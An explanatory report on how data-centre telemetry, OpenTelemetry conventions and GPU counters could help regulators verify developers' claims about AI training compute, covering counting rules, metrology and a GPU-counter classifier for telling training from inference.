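# Telemetry as evidence for AI governance: what logs of training and deployment could verify

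## What telemetry is and why it has been proposed as evidence

Telemetry consists of the readings and event records that hardware or software sends out automatically while it runs. A data centre that trains AI models or serves them to customers produces a great deal of it, including the power each processor draws, its temperature, when a job starts or fails, and how long a request takes. Engineers use these records to find faults and hold down costs. Some people who work on AI governance think the same records could help outsiders check whether an AI developer's statements about training and deployment are true.

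Rules on AI computation mostly concern training, which changes a model, rather than inference, which runs a finished model, for instance to answer users' questions. A US executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in which people usually count AI computation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, cite a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement that would monitor and restrict training above certain sizes but allow inference. Under such an agreement, somebody would have to check claims like "this cluster ran only inference last month", where a cluster is a set of machines that work together on shared jobs.

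The operator is the party that controls the hardware and its software. This is often the AI developer, but a developer may instead rent chips from a cloud company. The operator's declaration is its statement of what work the hardware ran, and the verifier is the outside party, such as a regulator, that checks the declaration. Rahman and Tajdari consider two parties that might cheat, a cloud tenant and a hardware operator. The tenant controls the programs it runs on rented chips but not the operating system underneath, so the cloud company can take readings that the tenant cannot tamper with. The hardware operator is harder to check because it controls the whole software stack, including the programs that take the readings, and this is the case an outside regulator faces.

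Several kinds of records could help check the claim. A job log lists the programs that ran and the machines that ran them. Power and memory readings from each chip could help distinguish training from inference, which tend to load a chip differently. Neither is much use without an inventory of the chips, because a verifier with flawless records from 9,000 chips could still miss another 1,000 in the next hall.

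*OpenAI's Telemetry*, an essay from July 2025, argued that regulators should start from what companies already measure. Internal metrics give some indication of what a company is optimising for, and a log entry for every time a content filter fires is better evidence of a working safeguard than a promise in a policy document. The essay suggested using OpenTelemetry, a software standard, to make records from different companies comparable and to share them with auditors. Its author also asked ChatGPT for the usage data it held on the author, then calculated the same statistics from exported conversation data. Most of the figures disagreed, which suggests that auditors need the records themselves rather than a chatbot's account of them.

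### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard and a set of free tools for producing telemetry from software and sending it on. Before it existed, each vendor of monitoring tools had its own format and code libraries, so a company that changed vendors had to replace the libraries in its programs. Two earlier attempts at a common standard, OpenTracing and Google's OpenCensus, merged to form OpenTelemetry in May 2019, according to the project's own history.

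Volunteers and company engineers maintain the OpenTelemetry standard under the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. On 21 May 2026, CNCF announced that OpenTelemetry had reached graduated status, its highest maturity level. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) counts more than 12,000 contributors from more than 2,800 companies and lists Anthropic among the organisations that rely on the standard. Graduation requires wide production use, documented governance, stable interfaces and an independent security audit. Those are good reasons for a company to trust the software with its own monitoring, but they have no bearing on whether an outsider should trust the company's records.

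Telemetry starts with instrumentation, which is extra code that records what a program is doing. A programmer writes this code or uses a library that already contains it. As the program runs, the instrumentation emits spans, metrics and log records. A metric is a number measured repeatedly, such as memory in use. A log record describes a single event and gives the time it happened.

A span is the record of one unit of work, with a name, a start time, an end time and attributes, which are labelled values such as the web address a user requested. It also has its own identifier, the identifier of the trace it belongs to and, unless it is the first, the identifier of its parent span. A trace is the whole set of linked spans for one request or task. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* gives a toy example with three spans. The first, "hello", lasts 486 microseconds and has no parent. The other two, "hello-greetings"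 and "hello-salutations", share its trace identifier and have "hello" as their parent. These identifiers let software rebuild the order of events even when the spans come from different machines or data centres.

The example also gives "hello-greetings" an end time four hours after that of the request it was part of, which must be a typo. The record is still well-formed, so a check of the format alone would not catch the error.

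Attributes are comparable across companies only if everyone uses the same names for the same things. Semantic conventions define those names and their meanings. OpenTelemetry (2026) explains that these conventions let people who have never worked together instrument different libraries in different programming languages and still record a web request in the same way. This consistency is probably the standard's most attractive feature for a verifier comparing five developers.

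The records then usually pass through a program called the collector. OpenTelemetry's *Architecture* describes it as a set of pipelines. Each pipeline has receivers, which take data in, and exporters, which send it to storage or an analysis tool. It can also have processors in between, which can add or remove attributes, keep only a random sample of the records, filter out whole categories, or generate new data. One sample configuration copies an attribute to a new name and deletes the original. These changes are routine, since a busy service produces far more telemetry than anyone wants to store.

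One receiver can also feed two pipelines that process the same data differently. An operator could therefore send a verifier a live copy of its records with little extra work. But it could also keep the full records and send the verifier a reduced version, and the verifier would have to rely on the operator's account of how the collector was configured.

### GPU counters

Most AI computation happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), which report readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use. These readings are called GPU counters. On NVIDIA chips, programs obtain them through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML).

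Rahman and Tajdari use nine of these counters, read once a second:

- GPU utilisation and memory utilisation, in per cent
- memory used
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processing cores and of the memory
- data sent and data received over PCIe, the link between the chip and its host computer

Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation provides this telemetry, and reading it does not measurably slow the work down. An alternative is detailed profiling, in which a tool follows each small program on the chip. But the profiler that one such scheme depends on adds between 1,200 and 5,300 per cent to the running time, which is too much for a commercial data centre.

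The counters contain no code, model weights or training data, which should make developers more willing to share them. At nine numbers a second, each GPU produces about 23 million numbers in a 30-day month, and a cluster of 10,000 produces about 230 billion. That is a manageable amount of data, but it gives little detail about a month in which each chip may have carried out more than 10^20 arithmetic operations.

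The counter labelled "GPU utilisation" measures the share of time in which any program was running on the chip. It is easy to misread, because a small program can keep it at 100 per cent while leaving most of the arithmetic units idle.

### Training and inference

A neural network is a long series of calculations that depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training repeats a three-phase step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the network produces predictions for a batch of examples, and the software computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, the software computes the gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. In the optimiser update, the software uses the gradients to adjust the weights. Inference uses only forward passes and leaves the weights unchanged.

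The backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so a single layer can illustrate why. In the forward pass, the layer multiplies an input x by a table of weights W, with m rows and n columns, to produce an output y = Wx. This takes about 2mn operations per example, made up of mn multiplications and roughly as many additions. The backward pass starts with the gradient of the loss with respect to y. From this, the software computes the gradient for x, which it passes to the previous layer, and the gradient for W, which it uses to update the weights. Each computation takes about 2mn operations. The two passes together therefore take about 6mn operations, three times as many as inference on the same example. The optimiser adds little because it updates each weight only once per step, however many examples are in the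 batch.

Rahman and Tajdari treat this ratio as a physical constraint on cheating, because more operations flip more transistors and use more energy. But the constraint applies per example. A chip that answers three times as many questions as another chip has training examples does as much arithmetic, and the two chips' total energy use may look much the same. Telling them apart also requires other signals, such as the extra memory that gradients and optimiser data occupy, or the regular timing of training steps.

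Reinforcement learning further blurs the line between training and inference. A model generates answers, a program scores them, and the optimiser then changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. NVIDIA's *NeMo Lens* lists the stages of this process that NVIDIA's software can record, with "rollout" and "generation" well before "policy update". Generating the answers is inference, so an operator could do it on one cluster, update the weights on another, and truthfully declare that the first cluster ran only inference. Better sensors will not settle whether an agreement should accept that declaration, because the answer depends on the agreement's definitions.

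### What the conventions cover

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for GPU metrics* defines fields for GPU data in and out, memory size and use, utilisation, errors and health. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for common hardware metrics* adds energy in joules for any component. Both have the status "Development", so the definitions may still change.

Both also serve people who look after machines, and their details reflect this. The utilisation field can distinguish only between "encoder", "decoder" and "general" tasks. The first two refer to video, so training and inference would both count as general. The chip's serial number is recommended but not compulsory. The compulsory identifier need only be unique within a single host machine, and the host's identity has to come from settings that the user supplies. A verifier who wanted to count chips would have to require the optional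 fields.

OpenTelemetry has no convention for training runs. The closest one, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, is also in Development and describes calls to a model that already exists. NVIDIA's NeMo Lens library, which adds OpenTelemetry to training software, has its own names for fields such as the iteration number, loss, learning rate, gradient size and tokens processed per second. NVIDIA's *Semantic Conventions* states that these fields "do not exist upstream", meaning in the common standard. NVIDIA uses the library in Megatron-LM, its tool for training large language models, and in two reinforcement learning projects. A developer with its own training code can choose other names for everything, and only the developer could then tell a verifier what they mean.

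### The open telemetry proposal

In 2026 an author who builds tools for telling training from inference on GPUs made what may be called the open telemetry proposal. The author argues that any agreement to slow or limit AI development will need measurements that several parties accept, and that developing them will take years. GPU counters already exist, and reading them takes almost no resources. Publicly funded clusters could therefore begin now to publish readings from real work, labeled by the kind of work, perhaps through a shared observatory. Researchers could use these readings to find out what the counters can and cannot establish. The author accepts that an operator can forge the counters and offers them only as a first layer, to be followed by external sensors and cryptographic methods.

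The "open" in the proposal's name means that the readings would be public. The proposal is unrelated to the OpenTelemetry standard, although someone could send the readings in that format. OpenLIT, a monitoring tool, already exports GPU counters under OpenTelemetry's names and adds its own fields for what the convention doesn't cover. A plain table of numbers would work just as well for the proposal. OpenTelemetry was developed around what programs record about their own work, while the proposal relies on what the chip reports regardless of which program is running.

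### Meaning, authenticity and completeness

A verifier who receives a month of records for the cluster has to establish separately that the records mean what they seem to mean, that they are authentic, and that none are missing, because any one of these can be false when the other two are true.

Telemetry can be misinterpreted even when nobody is dishonest. The GPU-busy reading is one example, and the cluster that generates answers for someone else's training run is another. Even figures recorded under the same field name can come from different sources. OpenLIT can take its utilisation figure from NVML or from DCGM, a separate NVIDIA tool for data centres. With one setting switched on, it uses DCGM but switches to NVML whenever DCGM returns a blank. The source of a single column of figures can therefore change several times in a month, and the two sources may not measure exactly the same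 thing.

A hardware operator that controls the software between the chip and the verifier can change readings in transit or replay those from an earlier month when it had less to hide, so the verifier cannot assume they are authentic. OpenTelemetry's span format has no field for a signature. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results against a hardware operator depend on two guarantees that software alone cannot give: that the operator cannot switch off the counters or alter their values, and that it cannot feed invented readings into the verifier's channel. Today's chips do not fully provide these guarantees. Because current GPUs expose little telemetry that a verifier could trust, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) looks for signals in timing and memory behaviour instead.

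Companies are building some of the necessary technology for commercial reasons. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, for example, streams GPU telemetry out of data centres. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service includes attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software or firmware it is running. Attestation can confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. It is weaker evidence that the telemetry readings are accurate, because they reach the service through an agent program on the operator's own machine.

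Completeness is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a gap in the records can look like inactivity. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) explains that in ordinary engineering, an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, and every service can appear healthy while one transfer between them silently drops events.

For training software, NVIDIA's *Span Groups* recommends a default production setting that records the job as a whole, its checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and its evaluations. Spans for the forward and backward passes and for the optimiser appear only if someone turns on a more detailed setting. Even then, according to NVIDIA's *Overview*, only one process in a distributed job exports telemetry by default, though the job may have thousands. If the telemetry library is absent, the training code still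 runs but emits no telemetry. In NVIDIA's reinforcement learning software, telemetry is off until someone switches it on, according to NVIDIA's *Observability*. These choices are sensible for engineers who want speed, but they mean that a month of logs without an optimiser span could come from either an inference cluster or a training cluster on its default settings.

How much a gap in the logs matters depends on the claim. A developer can support a claim that it tested a model on 3 March with one good record of the test. But a claim that a cluster ran only inference for a month covers every chip and every minute, so a few unrecorded hours after a reboot or a network fault are enough to leave it unproven.

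## Measurement concepts and the computation used in training

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models, so its developer has extra duties to assess its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach the threshold. A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules.

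Developers calculate the total computation used in training from quantities such as the size of the model, the number of GPUs and the length of the run, because no chip displays it. To check this figure, a verifier has to know exactly what it includes and how far off it might be. People who calibrate scales and electricity meters have long dealt with similar problems, and their vocabulary is useful here.

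### Terms from metrology

The 2012 edition of the International Vocabulary of Metrology, the standard dictionary for the science of measurement, defines a measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". A steel rod a metre long grows by about a hundredth of a millimetre for each extra degree, so an engineer who needs its length to that precision has to include the temperature in the definition of the measurand. If the definition leaves the temperature out, two careful people can get different answers and both be right. Metrologists call the resulting doubt definitional uncertainty, and a better instrument cannot reduce it.

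To calibrate an instrument, a technician first compares its readings with known values, then uses the comparison to convert later readings into results. For training computation, the known value could come from matrix multiplication. Multiplying an a × b matrix by a b × c matrix takes about 2abc operations, so a million multiplications of two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices take about 2 × 10^18 operations. A technician could run these multiplications on a GPU and compare the readings from its counters and logs with that total.

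Software that counts operations needs the same kind of check. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) first estimated FLOP with a tool called calflops. The tool left out the multiplications inside the attention layers, where a model relates parts of its input to one another, so the totals for the affected runs had to be recomputed.

A result has metrological traceability if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a recognised reference, with each link adding some uncertainty. (The traces that OpenTelemetry records are unrelated.) For example, an inspector might check a shop's scales with weights that a regional laboratory has compared with a national standard. The times in a training log could be traceable in this sense, because a data centre can set its clocks by a national time service. The chip's peak speed usually comes from a datasheet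 and its utilisation from the developer's own software, and neither source is a calibration.

Measurement uncertainty is a number describing the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the quantity being measured, given the available information. Without it, a verifier who sees a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP can't tell whether the true value might be above the EU threshold.

A reference material is a substance uniform and stable enough for a particular use in measurement, such as steel with a certified carbon content. Laboratories measure it to test their own methods. The nearest equivalent for training would be a reference run with a fixed model, dataset and number of steps, and an operation count that everyone has agreed on in advance. The comparison is loose because a reference run may be less stable than a steel sample, since updating the compiler may change the run's duration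 and power use.

### What to count

"The computation used to train a model" could mean every operation the chips executed, or only those the training algorithm needs. Several groups have tried to settle which operations to count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published a brief called *Measuring Training Compute*. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) criticises that brief and proposes seven principles meant to be harder to game. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives outside experts' advice to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

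The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) followed in July 2025. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their counting rules are in an annex and differ from the other three sets in several places.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
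|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | All count equally | No rule | All count equally | All count equally |
| Recomputation to save memory | Out | In | In the hardware-based estimate only | Out |
| Discarded versions and experiments | Out | In | Out | Out if only people learn from them |
| Generating synthetic data | No rule | In, unless others released the data openly | Out if the data is reusable | In, unless the data is public |
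| Training a separate "teacher" model | No rule | In | Out if the teacher stays fixed | Out |
| Tolerance | Approximations that change the total by under 5% | Reasonable estimates, with documentation | No detailed tracking for techniques that total under 20% | 30% of the reported estimate |

Some of these disagreements hardly affect the total and others change it several times over.

Crashes account for a small part of the difference between the operations that chips execute during a training run and the operations that affect the finished model. When a chip fails, the developer goes back to the last saved copy of the weights and repeats the steps since then, so the original steps don't affect the finished model. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. But when Meta trained Llama 3, failures occurred about every three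 hours and lowered utilisation by only around 1 per cent.

Recomputation can increase the number of operations used in training by about a third. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers can discard them and calculate them again when needed. Doing this for the whole network adds another forward pass, which raises the total from about 6 operations per weight per example to about 8. The Frontier Model Forum excludes the extra work because it only replaces stored information and doesn't make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues consider exclusions like this loopholes. The Forum's reasoning seems right if the total is meant as a proxy for capability, but the exclusion makes the total harder to check, because GPU readings include the recomputation and a verifier would have to rely on the developer's account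 of how much to subtract.

Number formats cause relatively little trouble, because all three groups with a rule count each operation once regardless of format. They do this even though a chip can do roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. But for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations, Erben and colleagues suggest cutting the usual 6 operations per weight to as few as 0.16. They get this figure by dividing by the energy saved, so it is no longer a count of operations, and it doesn't fit their own rule that all formats count equally.

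Counting discarded versions can change the total by much more. A developer that trains ten versions of equal size and releases the best one would report a tenth as much computation under the Forum's rule as under Casper and colleagues' rule. Casper and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model, although V3 had learned partly from R1's outputs.

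The largest differences between counting methods come from data that models generate for training. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so more than 99 per cent of the computation went into producing the data. Their rules count this computation because the moves depended on the model's state at that moment and would have had little value for training a different model. They exclude the computation used to generate synthetic text that any developer could reuse. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate any data that isn't publicly accessible, even if the developer discards it, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts.

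Reinforcement learning of language models has the same pattern. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a run in which generating answers took 89 per cent of the FLOP and training on them took 11 per cent. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token (a word or fragment of a word) as inference, so by these percentages the model processed about 24 tokens during generation for every token it trained on. The software also dropped any group of answers that had all received the same score, since there was nothing to learn from comparing them.

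The Commission defines training compute in two ways. For models below the systemic-risk level, it means computation "directly contributing to parameter updates" (parameters are the model's weights). To decide whether a model has reached that level, the Commission counts all the computation used to train it, including computation for private synthetic data. On a strict reading of the narrower definition, only 11 per cent of the run in *Divergent Paths* would count, so the developer could truthfully report two totals that differ by a factor of nine.

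When a company further trains a finished model, regulators have to decide whose computation counts. The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Three companies could each add 30 per cent of the original compute in turn, nearly doubling the total, without any of them exceeding the threshold. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models that began as other developers' open-weight models, argues that the starting point becomes less and less relevant after a few generations of further training. Casper and colleagues would let a company exclude the compute used to train an open model that it downloaded from someone else. They suggest that regulators might still count the compute for a model the company itself released within the previous six months, since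 a developer could otherwise publish a half-trained model and exclude it from its total.

Nobody has shown which of these totals best predicts what a model can do, but a broad definition is easier to verify. GPU readings can't separate two techniques that run on the same chip at the same time, so every exclusion requires information from inside the developer's software. For this reason, Erben and colleagues recommend against excluding particular techniques, although their own rules exclude some.

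### Two estimates of one training run

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text. The calculation in the previous section gave about 6 operations per weight for each example in ordinary training. With P weights and D tokens, the total computation C is therefore:

C ≈ 6 × P × D = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Erben and colleagues call this the parameter-based approach. D, the number of training tokens, has to include repeats. One of the European Commission's example models has 2.6 billion weights and was trained on 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. Counting each token only once would give a total 164 times too low.

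The factor of 6 also depends on the training method. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gives multipliers for two kinds of reinforcement learning, excluding the computation used to generate answers. The multiplier for GRPO is 8 because a second, fixed copy of the model also processes each answer. For PPO it is 14 because PPO also trains another network, called the critic. The Commission excludes the training of such helper networks, so PPO's multiplier would apparently fall to 8. Some methods run no backward pass and instead try many slightly different versions of the weights and keep what works, using about 2 operations per weight per token for each version.

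A developer can also calculate the same total from the hardware by multiplying the number of GPUs N, the duration L in seconds, the peak speed of each chip H in FLOP per second, and the arithmetic utilisation U, which is the share of its peak arithmetic rate that a chip achieves. For example, the logs might show 16,000 GPUs running for 984,000 seconds (a little over 11 days), with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and a utilisation of 40 per cent.

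C = N × L × H × U = 16,000 × 984,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The agreement between the two estimates may mean very little, because developers usually calculate arithmetic utilisation from the number of tokens the model processes per second. Here each GPU processes about 953 tokens per second, and multiplying by 6 × 70 billion gives 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is 40 per cent of the peak. The hardware formula then multiplies that rate by the same number of GPUs and seconds used to calculate it, so it must give 6PD again. If the developer had lied about the number of tokens, both estimates would be wrong by the same factor and would still match.

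Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates so that regulators can compare them. The comparison is useful only if the utilisation figure comes from an independent source, such as a hardware counter for activity in the chip's matrix-multiplication units. Such a counter would also include recomputation, so a run that recomputed everything would have a hardware-based estimate of about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP even if the developer was honest.

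The GPU-busy reading, the counter labelled "GPU utilisation", is no substitute. During a well-run training job it could easily be 98 per cent. In place of the 40 per cent, it gives:

C = 16,000 × 984,000 × 10^15 × 0.98 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU threshold, but the real total is well below it. A developer could make the mistake in good faith, because the European Commission describes U only as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". The Commission's own examples assume 50 per cent, which makes sense for arithmetic utilisation but would be strangely low for a GPU-busy reading. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for training language models, so even arithmetic utilisation needs to be measured. For example, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a model that took 370,000 hours of GPU time, but the total could be anywhere from 2.6 to 7.9 ×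 10^23 FLOP across that range.

The peak speed also has to be the one used to calculate the utilisation. If the developer's chips used 8-bit arithmetic, their peak would be about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and the same number of tokens per second would correspond to a utilisation of 20 per cent. The total wouldn't change. But a verifier who combined the 8-bit peak with the original 40 per cent would get 1.26 × 10^25, which would again wrongly put the total above the threshold.

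Sometimes the records don't support this kind of calculation at all. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026) reports a total of about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP over roughly 25 runs. It doesn't report arithmetic utilisation, because the researchers had neither a verified chip count nor a consistent definition of useful FLOP across the archived runs. Some timing logs were also missing. In the surviving logs, one run did about five times as much useful computation per hour as another, so hours alone would have been a poor guide to FLOP. The researchers couldn't fully reconstruct the runs, even though the runs were small and nobody was trying to conceal anything.

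### An uncertainty budget

An uncertainty budget lists each source of doubt in a measurement and combines them. The hardware formula multiplies its inputs, so if their errors are independent, the relative uncertainties combine like this:

u(C)/C = √[(u(N)/N)² + (u(L)/L)² + (u(H)/H)² + (u(U)/U)²]

Here u stands for the standard uncertainty of a quantity, roughly the size of a typical error. The percentages below are guesses, just to show how the method works.

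| Input | Value | Standard uncertainty | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs (N) | 16,000 | 1% | Failed chips and spares |
| Duration (L) | 984,000 s | 2% | Restarts and pauses |
| Peak speed (H) | 10^15 FLOP/s | 1% | Rounding in the datasheet |
| Arithmetic utilisation (U) | 40% | 10%, or 4 percentage points | Sampling, and changes during the run |

The combined uncertainty is √(1² + 2² + 1² + 10²), or about 10.3 per cent. Metrologists often double this to get a range that should contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. Here that range is 5.0 to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, all of it below the threshold. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from utilisation, and it would still be 10 per cent if the other three inputs were known perfectly. A verifier who can improve only one input should therefore choose utilisation.

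An uncertainty budget doesn't show whether the right quantity was measured. If someone entered a GPU-busy reading of 98 ± 1 per cent, the total would be 1.54 × 10^25 FLOP with an uncertainty of less than 3 per cent, and this wrong figure would look like a better measurement than the correct one.

Some errors also have a known direction and should be corrected. The 6PD formula leaves out attention, which takes more computation when a model processes longer texts at once. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of 6 or 7 per cent. A similar correction would raise the example to about 6.7 × 10^24.

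The European Commission lets developers use any estimation method as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. For a reported total of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin runs from 4.4 to 8.2 × 10^24, which is entirely below the 10^25 threshold. But a developer that reported 8 × 10^24 could have used 1.04 × 10^25. The annex doesn't give a confidence level for the 30 per cent, so it is unclear whether the true value should fall inside the margin always, 95 per cent of the time or more than half the time. Some disagreements about what to count also change the total by more than the margin, since including full recomputation adds 33 per cent.

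This matters only for models near the threshold, and the strongest models may soon be far above it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP. A higher threshold would change which developers are near it without making anyone's estimate more accurate.

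Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models with enough public information and found that their estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They propose using the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two estimates, and note that it differs from each by a factor of only about 1.18. This is true of any two numbers that differ by a factor of 1.4, so it doesn't show that the mean is closer to the truth. If both estimates use the same false token count, averaging them won't remove the error.

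Their study also has a small inconsistency, in that the main text recommends the geometric mean and an annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is lower unless the two estimates are equal. For estimates of 0.85 × 10^25 and 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean (1.006 × 10^25) is above the threshold and the harmonic mean (0.992 × 10^25) is below it.

### How accurate GPU power readings are

If utilisation is the weak point, power readings might help, because a chip that does more arithmetic generally draws more power. These readings are also more likely than most GPU counters to be traceable to a measurement standard. National laboratories maintain references for the watt, and a technician can put a calibrated meter on a GPU's supply cables and compare its readings with those from the chip's own sensor.

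Yang, Adamek and Armour studied the built-in power sensors on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs in *Accurate and Convenient Energy Measurements for GPUs* (2024). NVIDIA's documentation gave an error of up to 5 watts either way, but they found that the error was closer to 5 per cent, so it grew with the load. For a chip drawing 700 watts, a 5 per cent error is 35 watts.

They also found that on two of NVIDIA's main data-centre chips, the A100 and the H100, the sensor covered only about a quarter of the running time. This makes little difference for a steady load, but during training, chips alternate between heavy arithmetic and waiting for data from other chips. If the sensor keeps sampling the same part of that cycle, its average can be off by much more than 5 per cent. The researchers could reduce the problem by repeating a short program many times and shifting its timing, but a verifier can hardly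 ask a developer to do that with a commercial training run.

Older sensors had other faults. In *Measuring GPU Power with the K20 Built-in Sensor* (2014), Burtscher, Zecena and Zong found that readings on NVIDIA's K20 lagged behind the real power, climbing gradually after a program started and taking time to fall after it stopped. A calibration for one generation of chips may therefore not hold for the next.

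Adding up readings across a large cluster cancels most of the independent sensor errors but not the errors that sensors share. If each of 16,000 sensors had an independent error of 5 per cent, the error in the total would be only about 0.04 per cent. If a shared design made every sensor read 5 per cent low, the total would be 5 per cent low however many chips there were. A verifier would need to calibrate a sample of chips to find out which case applied, and nobody has published such a test for a cluster of that size.

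Even perfect power readings would not give FLOP directly. In the example, a chip drawing 700 watts at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would use 1.75 trillionths of a joule per operation. That figure would differ with another number format or kind of chip, and moving data also takes energy. Later sections cover how well GPU counters can identify the type of work and how much computation an outside power meter could miss.

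### What AI measurement still lacks

The Singapore Consensus, a statement on AI safety research from a 2025 conference, lists better metrology as a priority, so that measurements of AI risk become precise and repeatable. Perrier (2025) argues in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that researchers across the field invent their own tests for qualities such as reasoning or robustness, and often have no sound way to compare the results. This is partly because they cannot measure such qualities directly and have to infer them from behaviour, much as psychologists infer intelligence from test answers.

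Training computation should be one of the easier things to measure. Operations can be counted and added, so two runs of 10^24 FLOP total 2 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas it isn't clear what adding two models' reasoning abilities would mean. Perrier includes hardware signals among the things that ordinary metrology could handle. The main things still missing are agreement and routine work.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has called on standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE to develop accounting standards for compute like those for money and energy. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the European Commission had still not requested any standards for general-purpose models. In the meantime, developers have the guidelines and a voluntary code of practice.

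A standard would first need to define what is measured, probably with separate entries for the computation used in pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and discarded runs. Casper and colleagues already ask for itemised reports that auditors can check. A regulator could use such reports to calculate a total under its own definition, and recalculate it if the definition changed. The rest of the report would still be useful if there were a dispute over synthetic data.

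Laboratories in other fields also compare their measurements with one another. They measure the same sample separately, state their uncertainties and check whether the results agree. Several AI laboratories could do this by carrying out the same reference training run on different clusters. The comparison of 23 models is the closest thing so far, but it relied on what developers had disclosed, and none of the models had an independently known total to check the results against.

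The labelled GPU readings in the open telemetry proposal could help researchers calibrate estimates of FLOP if the publicly funded clusters also published the number of weights, number of tokens and number format for each training run. Adding these fields would take very little work, and the operators of public clusters have less reason than companies to keep them secret.

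## Telling training from other work with GPU counters

To enforce a rule that restricts training but allows inference, a verifier may only need to know whether a cluster's GPUs were training a model, not how many FLOP they performed. In work published in June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether training can be detected from nine GPU counters read once a second.

The researchers carried out 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip, and recorded about 117 GPU-hours of readings. Training accounted for 867 of the runs. Of these, 446 were ordinary jobs, some of which trained language models with up to 70 billion weights, and in the other 421 the researchers disguised the training as something else. Another 352 runs were inference, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 covered scientific computing, video rendering, cryptocurrency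 mining and idle chips. The runs took about 65 hours of clock time in total, so the average run lasted less than three minutes.

### How the classifier works

The software cuts each run into 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their readings. For each window it calculates 166 numbers, known as features. Most are simple statistics, such as the mean, the maximum and the spread, and there are 13 of these for each of the nine counters. Another 15 describe how closely utilisation, memory use and power resemble their own values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier. The rest include the trend in memory use and any regular cycle in power.

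The timing features are meant to capture the steady rhythm that training can produce in a power recording by repeating the same step. But one reading a second can't properly capture a cycle shorter than two seconds, and a small model's training steps may be much shorter.

A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree sorts windows through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the average power exceeds some value. Each tree learns its questions from a different random sample of labelled windows, and the trees' combined answers give a probability that the window shows training. Three other methods did worse, though not all by much. The weakest, logistic regression, reached 89.8 per cent accuracy. It adds up the features with fixed weights, so its lower score suggests that much of the information is in combinations of features.

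Rahman and Tajdari propose a version for actual use that has two forests. The first uses all the features to separate AI work from everything else. The second separates training from inference and leaves out the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed. Those levels vary from chip to chip and model to model, so a forest that relied on them might only learn to recognise the jobs in the dataset.

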